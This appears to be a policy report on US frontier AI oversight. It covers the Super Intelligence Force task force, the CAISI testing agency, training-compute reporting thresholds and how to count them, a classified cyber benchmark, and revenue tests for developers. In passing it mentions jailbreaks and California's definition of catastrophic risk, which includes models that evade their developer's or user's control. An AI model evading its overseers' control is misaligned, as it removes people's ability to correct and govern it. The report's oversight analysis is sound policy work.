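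In practice, the arrangement may differ from the one in the order. Curi's sources describe the voluntary reviews as "managed within the Commerce Department" and say they have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two accounts could both be true if the three lead agencies set the benchmark and the terms while CAISSI, which already had model-testing staff and agreements with these companies, handles the day-to-day reviews. The unpublished framework would presumably show who does what.

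### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to pull these efforts together, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leading members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

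The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The 120 days began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so they end around February 12, 2027.

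Its work so far has three parts, which Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, sets out:

- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord that AI companies signed in September.
- Michael is building a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).
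- The President's council of science advisers is writing a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability".

The third part brings back biology and human control, which the 2026 order left out. But officials won't learn what next year's models can do from a one-time report by outside advisers. Stan, citing Bloomberg, writes that participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

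The task force has no testing laboratory, and none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which has the testers. A presidential announcement can't give the task force power over companies, and its leaders have only the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can investigate deceptive business practices, but that is different from finding out what a model can do.

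They also disagree among themselves and with other members of the administration about how much oversight is wise. Curi places Michael and Sacks among those wary of new regulation and of any slowdown, and Bessent and Wiles among those who favor some oversight. So one of the administration's skeptics is designing its incident-reporting system, and he may build a lean one that companies use or a weak one. Choosing Clayton raises a separate difficulty because the intelligence director normally works on foreign threats. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Companies will want to know whether intelligence agencies can read their incident reports and use them for other purposes.

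### A standards body or a regulator

Developers have lent CAISI unreleased models with weakened safeguards partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If the center could also fine a company or block a release, the company's lawyers would get involved before its engineers shared anything useful. In aviation, NASA runs the confidential system for pilots to report their mistakes because it doesn't regulate them. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses.

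A standards body, however, has no good response when a company stops cooperating. It also tends to depend on the industry's goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid conclusions that companies would dislike. The pending bills in Congress would put a regulator in Commerce, so it matters whether CAISI becomes that regulator or supplies tests to a separate office. The 2023 order's division between BIS and NIST is a better model than a merger. Companies would know that one office is required to ask them for information, and that they can tell the other more because it has no power to punish them.

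A third possibility is to let the industry regulate itself under government supervision. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, says he expects Clayton to encourage something like this. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers. Nguyen doubts that anyone would trust six AI companies to define safety for themselves, and wants other members and public-interest groups to have a say. The comparison with finance is imperfect, as Nguyen partly acknowledges. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm dominates it, and federal law backs its rules. A group of six AI companies with no statute behind it would lack both safeguards.

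### Secret or public work

Some secrecy is necessary. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign hackers might learn from the questions which weaknesses worry American officials. Classified intelligence also makes tests more realistic. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in a test they can't see, and a developer without cleared staff may struggle to dispute a result.

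These reasons apply to test questions and results much more than to the rules of the program. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework that the White House is withholding is not. A White House official said, in effect, that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that isn't secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, September 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework and criticism from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. The allegations included a fear that the administration could use a secret process to hide corruption. Officials can't easily rebut that allegation, fair or not, while they withhold the rules.

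The choice of agency largely determines how much the public will see. The NSA classifies its work by habit, usually for good reason, while NIST publishes. When CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, NIST announced the assessment on the center's public page. NSM-25 made good use of this difference by assigning public methods to the institute and classified tests to the agencies that held the relevant secrets. A new order could restore that arrangement without the rest of the memorandum.

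### One lead agency or several

Kupor told Curi that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. The case for this is that the dangers differ, and the people who understand nuclear weapons, bank networks and computer chips work at different agencies. Moving them all into one agency would take years, and many of them would leave.

But when several agencies divide the work, companies have to answer overlapping questions, and each agency can assume that another is watching. A gap can open in biology, for example, because CAISSI's mission includes it but the 2026 order's main testing process covers only cyber capability. Dividing the work also makes it harder to compel companies to provide information under section 705, because the government must first make sure that no other agency has adequate data, and that is harder when five agencies each hold some of it.

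A lead agency doesn't need to do all the testing. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a task force on national security testing, known as TRAINS, with members from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Under an arrangement like that, one office deals with the companies and tracks every test, and each specialist agency runs the tests in its own field. On the evidence so far, CAISI is the best candidate for that office. It already has agreements with companies, its mission covers more than hacking, and the reviews under the 2026 order seem to have ended up in its department. It would need a written right to see the other agencies' results, or at least a summary at the right classification level, because otherwise it would lack information about the most dangerous capabilities.

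### A national AI laboratory at Commerce

CAISI may be too small and too tightly bound by federal hiring rules to monitor frontier AI well. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a separate National AI Laboratory, which Commerce would sponsor and an outside organization would run. It would be a *federally funded research and development center*, which means the government would pay for it and set its goals, but its staff would not be civil servants. The proposal's main example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. NASA decided to send a rover to Mars, and the laboratory built and ran it.

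An outside laboratory is appealing because it could pay more than the civil service. According to the proposal, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum for nearly all government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum. The laboratory could also let researchers publish, which many can't do in industry. It would develop ways of measuring models, evaluate new ones, look for security weaknesses and advise Commerce on export controls. It could be either a prototype with a few dozen people or a full laboratory comparable to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff. An expanded CAISSI would oversee it.

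Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, which is a problem because several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time. Commerce would also have to show that no existing institution can meet the need, and that it has enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work. The proposal also concedes that earlier centers have drifted beyond their missions, and that Energy's attempts to supervise its laboratories more closely brought complaints of micromanagement.

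Nguyen would have an existing institution, either Sandia National Laboratories or the Software Engineering Institute, link the companies' standards work to the national security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists considers the Software Engineering Institute a poor fit for Commerce because its mission is to serve the Defense Department. Both can be right, since Nguyen needs a body that understands defense priorities and the federation wants one that evaluates models for the whole economy. Commerce could contract with an existing laboratory for the most urgent tests and decide later whether to create a new one. A laboratory of either kind would have no subpoena power, so it would depend on CAISI's agreements or a demand from BIS to get developers to cooperate.

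## Counting training compute against a reporting threshold

An agency assigned to monitor frontier AI needs a rule for deciding which companies to question. The 2023 order and most later laws use a compute threshold, while the 2026 order relies on its classified cyber benchmark. Counting the operations used to train a simple model is easy arithmetic, but two careful engineers could disagree about whether a current model crosses the threshold, because the total depends on which parts of the work they include.

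### Why regulators chose compute

Developers can estimate training compute before a model exists, so an agency can ask questions while the plans could still change. Capability tests can't be run that early because they need a model to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, also support using training compute on the grounds that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are detectable because they need physical infrastructure and a lot of power.

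A high threshold also limits how many companies have to report. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at 40% of its rated speed, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Universities and small startups don't spend that much on one model, so they don't have to report. When BIS proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

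### The thresholds side by side

| Law or order | Line (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order | More than 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 2023 order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 | In force |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 | In force as guidance |
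| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Biden set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models because models that learn from DNA and protein sequences are much smaller than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. But the lower threshold applied only to models "using primarily biological sequence data", so a developer could have mixed the same sequences with a larger amount of ordinary text and faced the 10^26 threshold instead. The EU's 10^23 threshold doesn't cover this case either, since it applies to models that generate language, images or video.

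The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a developer that passes 10^25 operations, or learns that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply evidence, and the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Biden's order gave developers no similar way to argue that a model above the threshold was less capable. Its figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which had not happened when Trump revoked the order.

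### Counting from parameters and tokens

A model's *parameters* are its weights. A *token* is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. A *dense* model uses all its parameters on every token.

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore about

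C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Two examples show how this works:

- A model with 10^12 parameters and 2×10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 operations. It is over every line in the table.
- A model with 4×10^11 parameters and 1.5×10^13 tokens takes 3.6×10^25. It is over the EU's systemic-risk line but under the American general line.

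D is the total number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. One model in the European Commission's annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. In the annex, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP, which is over the 10^23 line, while a model more than six times larger stays under it at 7.5×10^22 FLOP because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

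The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The Commission says developers can ignore this work if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the passage's length in tokens. This test appears to be a mistake, and practically every language model passes it. The paper that the Commission cites, Jared Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), uses the model's *width* instead of its number of parameters. Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. By the paper's arithmetic, a model with a width of 16,000 that trained entirely on 200,000-token passages would need about twice as many operations as the formula gives. The undercount is small for most training, which uses shorter passages, but it could matter for a model near the reporting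 threshold.

### Counting from chips and time

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is each chip's maximum operations per second, and U is *utilization*, the share of that maximum that the chips achieve. A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second performs 4×10^19 operations per second at 40% utilization. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in under three days.

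Outsiders can use this method when a developer keeps its parameter count secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is rated at about 3×10^14 operations per second. If the chips ran at 35% of that rate for 95 days, training GPT-4 took about 2.2×10^25 operations, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a fifth of 10^26.

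Utilization is the weakest part of the estimate. An outsider who assumes 50% utilization gets an answer two-thirds higher than one who assumes 30%. Developers know their own utilization, but they also have to exclude some operations from the count. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and the EU count excludes those repeats.

The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%, reports it to two significant figures and documents its assumptions. A developer could therefore report 9.0×10^24, just below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.1×10^25, and still be within the margin.

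### Choices that change the count

Number precision is the easiest counting question to settle. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and the 2023 order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also made no distinction. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, however, so the developer's estimate depends on which speed rating it uses. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit rating would report about half the true total.

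A bigger error is possible with *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many internal networks. According to its developer, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3×10^24 operations, well under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0×10^25, well over it. The lower figure is the right one, because the Commission offers the 6 × P × D shortcut only for dense models, and developers of other models should count the operations the model actually performs.

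Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the model in the second example above, with 4×10^11 parameters, generated and trained on 2.5×10^13 tokens in this way, that would add 8×10^25 operations and bring the total to about 1.2×10^26, above the American threshold. California's law expressly includes reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which should include the attempts. They can leave out the compute used to train the separate models that do the grading. The 2023 order didn't address reinforcement learning.

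*Synthetic data* is training material that a model has written. If it isn't publicly accessible, EU developers must count the operations used to generate it, including those for material they discarded. Generation can account for most of the count. If a developer keeps one token in ten and the two models are the same size, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training. The count excludes synthetic data that anyone can download, because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public data. It also excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

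Fine-tuning means further training for a particular purpose. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the EU treats the result as the same model and adds the new operations to the old total. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than about a third of the original training compute. A developer that merges two models must count the compute used to train both.

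*Distillation* trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The EU count excludes the compute used to train the parent, so a student can acquire much of the parent's ability while staying far below the threshold. Including that compute would put every small descendant of a large model over the threshold, even the harmless ones. As a compromise, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation itself used more than $5 million of compute.

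A US law that sets only a compute threshold leaves all these decisions to the developer's lawyers. The simplest remedy is to adopt the EU's list, correct the test for long passages and add a clear rule on reinforcement learning.

### How many models are over each line

No agency has published a list of models above either 10^25 or 10^26, and leading developers seldom disclose their parameter or token counts, so the available numbers are estimates. The research group Epoch AI identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 by June 2025. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that a significant number of developers worldwide had passed that threshold. Far fewer models were above 10^26 at the time, and Epoch estimates that they included xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. As of December 2026, the leading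 American companies' flagship models probably all exceed 10^26, at least if the count includes reinforcement learning.

The training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, which equals the difference between the EU and US thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

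The compute used in the largest training runs has grown less steadily than the trend in these figures. The news outlet Transformer describes a pause in very large runs, partly because companies ran out of chips and partly because researchers found ways to get more performance from the same compute. An Epoch researcher told the outlet that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. A forecast that extends the trend can therefore be wrong by a year or more in either direction.

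### Does compute still track capability?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which closely agree that the compute required falls by a factor of about three or four each year. At a threefold rate, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take under 10^25 a little more than two years later, so a developer could reach it without crossing even the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

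MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, so it measures how fast followers can catch up, including to levels that leaders reached long before. This figure is more relevant if the government is concerned about who else can build a dangerous model. Extending the rate for long would be rash, though. Three years at 60 times a year would imply that a capability that once took 10^26 operations needs fewer than 10^21, about a three-hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

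A recent case suggests that developers can train capable models with much less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small AI developer, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer operations, for about $0.5 million. Magic then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, to train a model that predicted text better than every publicly available open base model. By Magic's comparison with GPT-3, the larger run took roughly 1.6×10^24 operations, which is a sixth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a fiftieth of the US reporting threshold. Magic compared its work with open models, and the leading companies' unpublished methods may be just as efficient.

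None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses when answering. A *reasoning model* can write out a long chain of steps before it answers, and it often does better with more steps, so a user with a large budget can get more from it than its training compute would suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times faster than earlier models on most of its measures. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning by then, so the study can't separate its effect from that of longer reasoning. The one measure that showed no acceleration allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

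### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. *Perplexity* is the same measure on a different scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published on November 22, 2026, gives the company's loss figures and proposes that developers use the measure to set shared safety standards.

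Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the results, which showed loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Each further reduction in loss ordinarily takes a larger multiple of compute, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

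The cause of the drop in loss is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, much of the drop is a delayed catch-up that won't continue at the same rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, but doubts that it is. Still, OpenAI's test set is small, and the models don't all divide text into tokens the same way.

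The finding undermines a slow schedule for reviewing thresholds, because OpenAI's rate of progress changed within a few months, while a threshold set by statute could take Congress years to amend. It doesn't show that a fixed compute threshold has failed, because the loss figures don't reveal how many operations each model took. If OpenAI mainly used more chips, the operation count rose along with ability, and its models are now further above the threshold. If it mainly found better methods, other developers may reach the same loss below the threshold once those methods spread. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless OpenAI publishes the compute used for each model. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that dangerous abilities rose sevenfold.

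Pretraining loss also could not simply replace compute in a reporting law, because it misses gains made after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, lists this omission among the measure's limits. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rise about half as fast as they do at the open frontier. A compute count that includes reinforcement learning would register at least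 some of this additional training.

### Checking a developer's figure

No agency is known to have independently checked a developer's reported training-compute figure. Ansari finds that the American, EU and British systems all relied on developers' own numbers, and that none had built an independent technical way to verify them or detect undisclosed training runs. The 2023 order showed that an agency could run a compute-based reporting scheme, but nobody tested the scheme against a company trying to deceive the agency.

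An auditor can easily check one counting method against the other because they draw on different records. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used and for how long. Suppose those records show 70 million H100 hours for a run that the developer reports as 3.6×10^25 operations. Those figures imply that the chips averaged only about 14% of their rated speed. The low figure may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or chips that spent much of the time serving customers, but the auditor would know to ask the developer about it.

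Billing records don't cover a company that trains in its own data center, and no single cloud company can see all of a run that a developer has split among several. Ansari describes software that identified AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy, but in settings where no one was trying to fool it. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

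Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. H100s already have counters that could do this, but they are meant for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's low-level software may be able to alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. For the next few years, an agency has to rely on signed reports, access to a company's records and penalties for lying. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act provides for all three, while the voluntary agreements provide only what each company has agreed to.

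### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that agencies need the threshold only to choose whom to question first. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommend ways to update the numbers or replace the measure. On this view, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some paperwork, and the agency can then use tests to find out which models are dangerous. This is a good defense of a reporting duty, but a much weaker one of a ban or a licensing rule, where a wrong classification could block a useful product.

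Supporters of the threshold can also argue that it would still give early warning as algorithms improve. The company with the most compute can use the new methods too, so it will usually reach a new ability first, and the government will hear about that ability from a company above the threshold. That warning would come even if followers later reproduced the ability with a hundredth of the compute, but it wouldn't identify them. If the fear is that a small group could build a model that helps with biological weapons, officials need something other than a general compute threshold to find that group.

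Moving the threshold would help, but the two main trends are reasons to move it in opposite directions. As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. As methods improve, any given ability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The right direction depends on the agency's purpose. An agency that wants to follow the few most advanced developers should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, perhaps by setting it to a tenth of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold like that would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. An agency that wants to find every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower the threshold and accept many more reports about harmless models.

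Someone also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without new legislation, and Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce do the same. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. Given how quickly OpenAI's loss curve bent in 2026, a federal statute should let the agency change the threshold itself, within limits set by Congress, and require it to review the threshold at least once a year.

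## Triggers based on capability or company size

Officials want to know which models are dangerous and who can build them, and a compute threshold is a proxy for both. A *capability trigger* applies a duty to any model that scores high enough on a test. A *company trigger* applies it to any developer with enough revenue or spending, whatever its models can do. The 2026 order relies on a capability trigger, while California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

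### The classified cyber benchmark

Section 3(a) of the White House's 2026 order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber skills and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials, but doesn't need their agreement.

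It is unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model meets it. A summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), says the agencies set the threshold and the director designates models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs. If the federation is right, Treasury and CISA have no real say in how high the threshold is.

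A threshold also means little until officials specify the testing conditions. Suppose the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and the threshold were 60. A model might solve 50 with one attempt at each task, and 70 with ten attempts and better tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A model below the threshold at release could therefore exceed it later without further training, and the order doesn't require anyone to test it again.

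The unpublished framework seems to add more conditions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the framework, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, unlike a benchmark score. If officials apply it literally, a model as good at hacking as Mythos was in April 2026 will drop out of the framework once the leading models are well ahead of it, even though it will be just as capable of breaking into a hospital's network.

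### Choosing which models to test first

Nobody knows a model's benchmark score until someone runs the benchmark. The order invites developers to provide access to covered models, but officials usually need access to find out whether a model is covered. Section 3(b) deals with this by letting developers ask whether a model under development qualifies. The sequence is then:

1. A developer asks, or officials persuade it to.
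2. The developer lets the testers use the model.
3. The testers run the benchmark.
4. The NSA director consults the other officials and decides.
5. If the model qualifies, the developer may provide access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

The developer of a closed model may never get a score if it doesn't ask for one. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, and that many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out. Officials therefore seem to be choosing partly by reputation, which works for the known leaders but could miss a newcomer with a surprisingly good model.

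Although a top NSA official said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta reported, developers release far more models than any agency could test in depth. Using training compute as a first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, would be more practical than testing every model. The agency would still need a way to add models that the filter missed, for example after a tip from an outside researcher.

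Capability triggers can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Government testing reduces this problem unless developers can decline it. A statute could require testing of models from every developer above a compute or spending threshold, so that a developer could no longer avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities.

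### Secret thresholds

Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train a model for the test, and keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to aim for a score just below it. A developer that knew the threshold was 60 tasks out of 100 could stop improving a model's hacking skills at 59.

The drawback is that developers can't predict whether their models will be covered. Under the order, the government shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies want to find out early whether the models they are building are likely to be covered. A company can't plan a launch date, or promise one to customers, without knowing whether a review might come first. More than two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers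 as unanswered. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Keeping the threshold secret also favors large developers. A company that submits several models can estimate the threshold from the answers it gets, but a company submitting its first strong model has no earlier answers to use.

Staying below the threshold might not prevent the government from intervening in a launch. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created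 a De Facto Licensing System* describes both episodes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the action against Anthropic was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak.

Officials could give developers some certainty while keeping most of the protection against gaming. They could publish the kinds of skill they test and the consequences of designation, keep the questions and passing score secret, and promise each developer a written answer by a fixed date.

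### What a cyber test misses

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers risks that a cyber benchmark doesn't measure. Besides cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. The "national security risks" in the federal framework could include biological risks, but the 2026 order doesn't provide for a benchmark to measure them.

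A cyber benchmark also does not measure whether a model can automate AI research, the work of designing and training better AI systems. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that such a model could lead to a catastrophically dangerous successor even if it is not dangerous itself, and that developers will have strong incentives to build such a model because the danger is less obvious. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. A company could therefore make rapid progress in training methods by running a model it already has, without a new training run that would alert the government. Each improvement would also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which would weaken any fixed compute threshold.

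In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The government can't pace research automation without measuring it, so the request is a good argument for tracking it.

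A benchmark of research skills would help, but it wouldn't show how much a company relies on AI to do its research. An agency would also want to know what share of experiments AI systems design and run without a person, how much computing power they use, and how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability is falling. Most of these figures are known only to the developer. The developer might also keep its best research model for its own use, so a trigger that depends on release could miss it. This makes research automation easier to monitor through the company than through any one model.

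### Revenue and spending tests

Under SB 53, a *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but only large ones have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

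The California Assembly's privacy committee added the revenue test, set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among changes meant to answer opponents.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep audited accounts, but it is a poor measure of a company's ability to build AI. *More on SB 53* notes that the law counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. A supermarket chain that trained one large model would have the full duties, while a startup with billions of dollars from investors but no product would not, because investment isn't revenue. A fast-growing developer's new revenue also doesn't count until the next calendar year.

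A test based on AI spending fits the purpose better. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample language covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending lets the duty start before the money is spent, and counting only AI research and development excludes large companies that do little of it, such as supermarket chains.

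Companies have some freedom in what they count as AI research, so a spending test needs accounting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's costs and requiring itemized reports. It warns that narrower rules, such as ones that exclude discarded branches of a project, would let developers omit large parts of their work. For example, a company that spends $1.3 billion could get below a $1 billion threshold by excluding $400 million of failed experiments.

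### The argument for regulating the developer

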